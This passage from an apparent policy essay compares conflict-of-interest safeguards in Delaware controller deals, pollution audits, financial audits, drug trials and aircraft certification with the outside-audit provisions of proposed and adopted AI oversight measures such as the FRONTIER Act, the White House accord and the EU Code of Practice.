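Judges want safeguards in place before the bargaining starts because a controller who can offer them late can trade them for a lower price. He might agree to a shareholder vote if the committee accepts $15 a share instead of $17, and the shareholders would then give up $2 a share for a vote meant to protect them.

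Independence is hard to test from a list of current jobs and shareholdings. McInerney had left IAC seven years before the negotiations, so a rule about recent employment would not have covered him. But he had publicly thanked IAC's chairman for his opportunities when he left, and Seitz also considered whether McInerney might feel a "debt of gratitude" to the chairman and the company.

A committee's power to refuse means little if the controller can ignore a refusal. Holland describes a case involving Olin in which the committee's only task was to judge whether a non-negotiable offer was fair, and the majority shareholder had enough votes to complete the merger anyway. In a 1987 case, a court found a committee's members "truly independent" but thought they had lost their ability to bargain when the majority shareholder told them to accept $16.50 a share or it would proceed without them.

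Southern Peru's committee failed even though it had its own advisers. Goldman gave it an unfavorable analysis early on, then produced complicated scenarios that made the price look better. A committee that wants to approve a deal can use even a good adviser to justify it. In *Match*, the shareholders also alleged that the committee's financial adviser had a conflict of interest.

Companies can technically disclose a fact without making it easy to find. The main document that Match sent its shareholders before the vote didn't say that McInerney, one of the people negotiating for Match, had spent years working for IAC. It incorporated by reference another filing that did. The Court of Chancery thought this was enough, and the Supreme Court left the point for later.

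Coercion can make a poor offer look attractive. A Lynch officer testified that Alcatel had told him its hostile offer would be $12 a share. A price of $15.50 seems generous next to $12, even to someone who thinks the shares are worth $17.

Finally, judges look for a record of real effort. The *Southern Peru* defendants produced many of the committee's minutes too late for the trial, and never produced any for two meetings they said had taken place. In *Lynch*, one committee member did not testify, and the Supreme Court said it could infer from his absence that Alcatel had dictated the outcome. But a long record can mislead, so how far the terms moved, and why, is better evidence than the number of meetings. Southern Peru's committee worked for eight months, and Grupo México still got roughly the value it had first asked for.

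### What SB 21 changed

In March 2025, less than a year after *Match Group*, Delaware's legislature reversed much of it by passing SB 21. Under the amended Delaware Code, approval by either a committee or the disinterested shareholders protects most deals with a controller from claims for breach of fiduciary duty. A deal that takes the company private still needs both approvals, unless the defendants can show it was fair.

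| Stage | Buyout of the outside shareholders | Other deals with a controller |
|---|---|---|
| After *Lynch* (1994) | Either safeguard shifts the burden of proof | Either safeguard shifts the burden of proof |
| After *M&F Worldwide* (2014) | Both together bring light review | Disputed |
| After *Match Group* (2024) | Both together bring light review | Both together bring light review |
| After SB 21 (2025) | Both together prevent most claims | Either one prevents most claims |

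SB 21 also made the safeguards easier to satisfy. In the 2014 case, the deal needed a majority of all the shares held by outsiders, but the new law requires only a majority of the votes they cast. If outsiders hold 1,000 shares and vote 600 of them, approval now takes 301 votes instead of 501. A controller can also negotiate before offering the vote, as long as the vote is a condition of the deal by the time the deal reaches the shareholders.

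A committee must now have at least two members, all of whom the board has determined to be disinterested, and its approval must come from a majority of the members who are in fact disinterested. One member with a conflict no longer disqualifies the committee. At a listed company, if the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, a court must presume that the director is disinterested unless the plaintiff has "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Those rules mostly cover the previous three years, so McInerney would probably have passed, although a plaintiff could still have cited the $55 million.

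Southern Peru's committee would still fail today, because the law requires a committee to have authority to negotiate and reject the deal. But a lawyer could fix that by drafting a better mandate. The court would then ask whether the members had acted in good faith and without gross negligence. Strine thought the mindset he described affected people acting in good faith, so a similar committee might now protect a similar deal.

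For deals other than buyouts, SB 21 brings back the incentive *Lynch* created to use only one safeguard, because a second adds a chance of refusal and little legal benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that committees let through 40% of unfair deals and outside shareholders let through 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 20% would get past both, but a controller who needs just one approval can choose the more lenient group. The second check adds less if both groups rely on the same papers. For example, a committee that had never seen Signal's study would have been as badly informed as UOP's shareholders.

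### The challenge to SB 21

In May 2025 Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, sued over an asset purchase that Clearway had completed with its majority shareholder in April 2024. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), a committee whose members the board had judged independent under New York Stock Exchange rules had approved the deal, but the shareholders had not voted on it. Under *Match Group*, the committee's approval could at most have shifted the burden of proof, but under SB 21, which also covered earlier deals, it could defeat the claim.

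Rutledge argued that the law violated Delaware's constitution by taking away the Court of Chancery's power to do justice in such cases and by cancelling a claim he already had. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Justice Traynor explained that the Court of Chancery can still hear these claims, although the legislature has changed the rules for deciding them (quoted in Jenkins, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). Rutledge could also still bring his case, and the court doubted that expecting the old law to continue had given him a vested right to it.

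The ruling upheld the legislature's power to pass SB 21 but did not decide whether the law was a good idea. Supporters value predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the law as a response to uncertainty after decisions such as *Match Group*. Gilson and Schwartz's model of uncertain approval lends this argument some support. But *Match Group* had also set a fairly clear rule that defendants had to meet all six conditions or be ready to prove fairness. SB 21 made compliance easier as well as more certain, and making it easier is good only if the remaining safeguard works.

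Delaware also had to worry about companies leaving. Goshen (2025) notes in *Leaving Delaware* that Texas can offer Tesla protection from hostile takeovers and activist funds. He thinks the Court of Chancery has largely done its job but has limited power over shareholders and legislatures.

Critics object that the law favours the people it is supposed to restrain. Faruqi & Faruqi's *DExit Averted* concludes that the law shifts power to boards and controllers from shareholders who sue. A group of law professors backed Rutledge in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate Law Academics in Support of Appellant* (Alon-Beck, An and colleagues, 2025). The presumption of independence seems the weakest part of the law, because a controller can elect the board that decides which directors are independent of him.

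Many of the lawyers in this debate have a stake in it. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, which had defended IAC in *Match Group*, helped prepare the State of Delaware (2025) brief in favour of SB 21. Rutledge's lawyers at Bernstein Litowitz had represented academics who supported the shareholders against IAC.

Shareholders can still sue if a deal broke the company's charter or bylaws, or if someone knowingly helped directors breach their duties. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) warns that these suits may be hard to bring. Delaware's courts expect shareholders to investigate before they sue, and by then the deal may have closed. A shareholder who asks the court to stop a deal must also post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. The court can set a nominal amount, but a large bond could exclude shareholders who can't afford it.

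### Evidence from outside the courtroom

Court cases are a poor guide to how often safeguards work, because people sue over the deals that look worst. We can learn more from studies that compare companies before and after a rule change.

In 2011 Israel gave minority shareholders a veto over the pay of executives who were controllers or their relatives. Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh found that the reform reduced this pay. Some of the executives quit or worked for little or nothing, in circumstances suggesting that shareholders would not have approved their pay. A count of rejected proposals would miss these cases, because a controller who expects to lose a vote may never hold one. Pay is unusually easy to vote on, though, because shareholders can compare it with what other executives earn, whereas few could have valued Minera.

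In 2014, India began requiring shareholder votes on large related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its insiders or their other businesses. Interested shareholders could not vote. Nan Li found evidence that these votes reduced the amount insiders took from other shareholders. Companies still have an incentive to keep deals just under the size that triggers a vote, much as controlling shareholders in Bulgaria turned to other methods when share deals became harder to abuse.

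Fernán Restrepo compared Delaware buyouts by controlling shareholders before and after the 2014 ruling. After the ruling, more controllers offered both safeguards, a committee and a shareholder vote, and he found no clear sign that outside shareholders received worse terms. This suggests that lighter review did little harm when those safeguards took its place. But such buyouts are fairly rare, so a modest change in price would be hard to detect.

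These results offer little support for letting a committee's approval replace both the shareholder vote and the fairness trial, as SB 21 now does for most deals. The Israeli and Indian reforms let shareholders decide, and Delaware controllers who got lighter review after 2014 also had to win a shareholder vote.

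## Outside assessors and supervised self-testing in other industries

If AI developers are barred from evaluating their own models, outside assessors must do it, and they may have conflicts of interest too. Most auditors and inspectors work for firms that need clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Some industries instead let the maker run the tests under a regulator's supervision. Both approaches have produced good and bad results.

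### How an assessor comes to please its client

In a hypothetical case, an assessor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years. If reporting a serious fault carries an 80% chance of losing the client, an honest report costs the assessor $200,000 on average. If a false clean report costs nothing unless someone exposes it, and the chance of exposure is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make the honest report more profitable.

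Random re-checks that expose one false report in five would reduce the necessary penalty to $1 million. If the client also had no say in who assessed it, the assessor would lose no business by reporting honestly, and even a small penalty would be enough. Who selects the assessor and how often re-checks happen can therefore matter more than the size of the fine.

An assessor on a one-year contract has to worry about renewal every year. A long fixed term removes that worry and gives the assessor time to learn how the client works, but it also gives the two sides time to become friends. Assessors have something to lose if they are liable for their mistakes, which is why AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that AI developers buy insurance from companies that would risk their own capital on each assessment.

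Some researchers doubt that incentives are enough to keep auditors accurate. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, auditors might keep slanting their reports even when they had good reason to be accurate.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original scheme, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

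The scheme required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify firms that filed false reports. But many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

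Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system at about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, which they picked at random. The other plants carried on as before. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
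- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit. The next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

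Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. At these plants, auditors had reported 93% of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, as within the legal limit. In the back-checks, 59% of readings exceeded the limit. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant without standing out.

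| Particulate readings just under the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
| According to the back-check | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut this to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued, since assigned auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

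Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. This also counts against the view that impartiality is psychologically impossible, although assigned auditors had less time to grow close to their clients.

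About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system were polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

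The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, compared with over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have led plants to pollute less only where the plants expected serious penalties.

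Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depended on each other, because auditors could have pocketed the higher fee if nobody checked their work, and with back-checks alone, other plants would still have had reason to hire a lenient auditor. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that it had an effect. But they all became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase.

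In 2015 Gujarat adopted the main reforms statewide. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, adds that academic auditors recheck the work under the revised scheme. The experiment is weaker evidence about a permanent system because, as Duflo and colleagues warn, back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

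India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them from checking their own work. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' tasks still includes audits assigned by a project's owner. If that clause lets owners pick their auditor, it will undo much of the reform.

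### Financial auditors and the ban on side work

American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors. In the 1980s and 1990s, accounting firms also earned large sums by consulting for the companies they audited, and some reportedly treated the audit as a loss leader for this work. An auditor who upset management could therefore lose much more than the audit fee.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids an auditor from selling certain services to a company it is auditing, including bookkeeping, valuing assets, designing financial computer systems and running the internal audit. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, which put this part of the Act into effect in 2003, is based on the principles that an auditor must not act as the client's management, audit its own work or serve as the client's advocate.

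The SEC used bookkeeping to explain why nobody should audit their own work. An accountant who finds a mistake in books their own firm kept may hesitate to mention it, because the firm could lose the bookkeeping contract or face a lawsuit. The SEC's rule still lets an auditor use its own valuation experts to check a figure the client produced, but not to produce the figure.

The Act and the SEC's rules also limit personal ties between auditors and clients. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job with the client, the accounting firm generally can't audit that client until after a waiting period. The audit committee of the company's board must approve all services the company buys from its auditor. A new oversight board decides who may audit public companies, investigates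 them and can impose fines. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

Lisic, Myers and colleagues examined 46,864 sets of annual accounts from 2000 to 2013 in *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?* (2019). They treated a later correction to the accounts as a sign that the auditor had missed something. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies were more likely to have misstated their accounts if their audit firm earned a larger share of its revenue from consulting. They found no significant link after the Act.

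We would expect this if the ban worked, because accounting firms now earn most of their consulting revenue from companies they don't audit. But the new oversight board arrived at about the same time, so we can't attribute the whole change to the ban. The problem also persisted on a smaller scale. After the Act, companies that bought more of the still-permitted advisory services from their own auditor were more likely to misstate their accounts.

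Earlier studies disagree about whether side work harmed audits. Lisic and colleagues cite some that linked higher consulting fees to manipulated earnings, and others that found no effect or an improvement in the accounts. In 2004, William Kinney and colleagues found that companies that later corrected their accounts had bought more unspecified services from their auditors. They found no such link for systems design or internal audit, both of which Congress had banned. The principle behind the ban is sound, but Congress may have applied it to some services that were doing little harm.

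The ban also shrinks the pool of available auditors. *Analysis of the Sarbanes-Oxley Ban on Non-Audit Services* models the market as an auction and finds that fees rise because fewer firms can bid. When the SEC relaxed some of its independence rules in 2020, it described cases where a company could not replace its auditor because every other qualified firm also had a disqualifying tie. In a field with few experts, strict independence rules can leave no one eligible.

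### Credit ratings that the borrower buys

Companies that sell bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

This is a good design because differences between companies can't explain why two agencies disagree about the same company. It would also be odd for the gap to grow with the money involved if the agencies simply used different methods. But unlike the Gujarat researchers, Strobl and Xia did not assign the agencies at random.

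### Drug companies test their own drugs

An American drug company, known as the sponsor, designs, runs and pays for the trials that determine whether its own drug is approved, even though it has the most to gain from approval. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a protocol setting out how it will run the trial and what it will measure. It must also list most later-stage trials in a public register. When it applies for approval, it hands over data on individual patients, which FDA statisticians can reanalyse, and inspectors can visit the hospitals involved.

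Sponsors still get more favourable results than other researchers do. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled many comparisons of drug and device studies and found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to favour it.

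The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies try not to spend money on drugs that will fail. But a sponsor can also use an otherwise flawless trial to compare its drug with a weak rival or too low a dose of a good one.

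Sponsors can also choose which results to publish. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the sponsors published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in print and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. Readers of the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive.

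The same companies ran the same trials in both cases. The FDA got a more accurate picture because it knew about each trial in advance, had its original plan and received the results whether or not they were favorable. This is strong evidence that supervised self-testing can inform a regulator well, and that the same tests can mislead people who see only what the company chooses to publish.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar pattern in large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later did, after researchers were required to register their trials and name that outcome in advance. Treatments had also improved by then, which made further gains harder, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

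### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of the design meet its rules. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to its engineers. By the time it developed the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and managed them.

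Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but some important documents the FAA relied on still described the weaker version.

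The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

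In January 2020, another official committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, judged that delegation was effective and had contributed to aviation's excellent safety record. Both views can be right. The 737 MAX shows how badly delegation can fail when the regulator depends on the manufacturer to tell it where the risks are. But it doesn't prove that manufacturers can never help to certify their own aircraft, since the FAA has used delegation for decades, during which flying became remarkably safe.

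Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must approve each new employee a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Who pays an assessor seems to matter less than whether the company being assessed can choose it. Gujarat's plants still pay for their audits, and drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, but neither can switch to a more lenient assessor. Bond issuers can still shop for one, as Gujarat's plants could before the reform. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for AI audits partly to stop developers from doing the same.

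The more successful arrangements also let someone with no stake in the result examine the underlying evidence. In Gujarat, engineering colleges took their own samples, and the FDA can reanalyse patient data. The FAA had the authority to demand more from Boeing but didn't know what to ask for. Gujarat's original scheme had certified auditors, limits on repeat appointments and a threat of expulsion, but failed because almost nobody checked the readings.

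Requiring testers to commit to a plan before they see the results also helps. Without the original protocols, the FDA would have found it much harder to tell which antidepressant trials had failed. A back-check would not have solved this problem, because a sponsor can report every number accurately and still emphasise the wrong outcome.

The Gujarat researchers have the strongest evidence because only they randomly assigned the rule changes, but they studied something unusually easy to check. Two competent people who sample the same chimney within a couple of weeks should get similar readings. But whether a pilot would recover from a software fault is a judgment on which competent engineers may disagree, and a regulator can't settle it by repeating a measurement.

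## What AI laws, bills and pledges require of developers

The laws, bills and pledges that cover AI developers, or might soon, mostly let them choose their own auditors. Factories in Gujarat lost that choice after the reform there, though they still paid for their audits.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require large developers to undergo outside checks. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised similar checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California has a law called SB 53, and New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

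| Instrument | Who tests | Who checks | Who selects and pays the checker | If the assessment was misleading | May the developer rely on its own result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Developer | An auditor, once a year | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day if it knew | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers (bill) | Developer | The auditor and a licensed IVO | Developer, under funding rules still to come | The same, and the government can suspend a model that poses an imminent risk | Yes, unless the government steps in |
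| White House accord (pledge) | Developer | An outside auditor and a board committee | Developer | No penalty | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office | Developer for the evaluators, the Commission for its own checks | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Yes |
| SB 53 (law) | Developer | Nobody has to | Developer, if it uses anyone | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
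| RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Developer | Nobody has to | Developer, if it uses anyone | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Yes |

None of these measures bars developers from evaluating their own models. The bill, the pledge and the voluntary code add an outside check. The two state laws are binding, but neither requires anyone outside the company to check its tests.

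### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

The bill sorts developers by size. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if, over the past three years, it also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each group has all the duties of the smaller ones plus some of its own.

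The bill would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each developer would set the danger thresholds, test whether its models cross them, and use the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. But a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

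Every year, the developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, although the developer could require it to read sensitive material on site and restrict note-taking. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

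These rules would bar an auditor from owning shares in its client or earning a bonus for reporting no problems, but the client could still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

The yearly audit also measures the developer mainly against its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework can comply fully and still take large risks. An auditor could have given an opinion on whether OpenAI's framework required the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but perhaps only months after the release.

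### Independent verification for the largest developers

A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO. Unlike the yearly auditor, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model that promised great medical advances could carry more risk than a less useful one and still pass. The bill doesn't explain how an IVO should estimate the benefits or the risk.

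The IVO would monitor the developer continuously and report at least every six months. That schedule is slow for an industry in which Anthropic went from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 in about two months, but the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

Several of the details are well designed. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first, as Anthropic could with METR's summary. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require any of these to be random. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed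 to carry out. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list many minor faults to protect themselves from blame.

The bill's weak point is how IVOs are chosen and paid. Section 5, which sets out the IVO system, requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, so the developer chooses among the licensed ones, and it sets no payment terms. Section 4 bans tying the yearly auditor's fees to results. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. Those regulations could require random assignment or a central fund, or merely require IVOs to disclose who pays them. The evidence from other industries suggests that this choice could decide how much the assessments are worth.

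The bill's system is closer to after-the-fact review than to prior approval. A developer could release a model without waiting for the IVO's opinion, but it would have to publish its own test results by the day of release and disclose how much it had used outsiders. If the IVO later recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The IVO would then have seven days to tell the developer and the Under Secretary whether that response was adequate. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice, although the regulations could make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances.

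If an IVO found that a model was failing the standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

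### What a misleading report would cost

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report it publishes with a new model, or knowingly "convey a false impression" about a subject the report must cover. A developer that ran a test three times and published only the lowest danger score could break the second rule even if that score was accurate.

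But the rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the team reran the test because a server had crashed, and sincerely believed that only the last run was valid, it would probably have a defence. The rule would therefore catch deliberate deception more easily than honest bias, which may be the more common problem.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A misleading report that stayed up for 100 days could cost up to $100 million if a court treated it as one continuing violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, a daily fine of $1 million would be more than a fifth of revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, it would be less than 1%. The larger company might decide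 to pay the fines and delay correcting the report if the correction meant withdrawing a profitable model.

The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it has assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the court had dealt with any early motion to dismiss. Some protection is arguably justified, because few firms would take the job if one disaster could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, even a grossly careless IVO would risk little more than losing its licence.

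### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. The bill's six sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. They drew it from a larger package, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wants to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

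If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the largest developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until the middle of 2028 at the earliest. The IVO regulations would be due at the end of June 2027, and those developers would then have at least a year from the first licence to hire one.

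The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Developers would have a single set of rules to follow in these areas. The public would get a compulsory audit, which California and New York don't provide, but states could no longer try something stricter, such as assigning auditors at random.

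### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

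The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, whose parent company SpaceX took its place at a follow-up meeting on 3 December. At that meeting, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise about the independent board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the January date to review compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

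A company that misses a deadline under the accord faces no penalty. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms partly as "police yourselves". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

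The accord also does not define "independent". Avani Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality, because the accord has no rules for who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could review controls it helped design, which American law forbids financial auditors to do. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors, but her description of the gap is accurate.

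The board committee has a similar problem. Delaware's courts ask whether a committee's members are independent of the controlling shareholder and have the power to refuse, but the accord includes no such test. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can decide who sits on the board.

The accord is still an improvement for any signatory that had no regular outside audit. It also gives journalists and investors dates to check the companies against. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start", and the signatories accepted that its terms might eventually become law. If the companies publish their auditors' names, contracts and findings, outsiders can judge whether they took the promise seriously.

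An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also lets developers submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likens the scheme to a Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Government reviewers have an advantage over hired auditors because they don't need the developer's repeat business. But the developer decides whether to take part, and the companies with the most worrying results have the least reason to volunteer.

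### Europe's outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. They may refuse to sign it, as Meta did that year, but they must then show compliance in another way.

A developer that signs the Code must evaluate its own model and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

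The first exception needs the closest scrutiny because the developer itself compares the two models. Google argued that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations also covered its updated Deep Think mode, which shows how readily a company can treat a new product as an old one. The second exception is harder to do without while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering evaluators too little money or time.

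These outside evaluations are part of the assessment before release, so the Code is stricter on timing than the FRONTIER Act. But the evaluators cannot veto a release. The developer weighs their findings with its own and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

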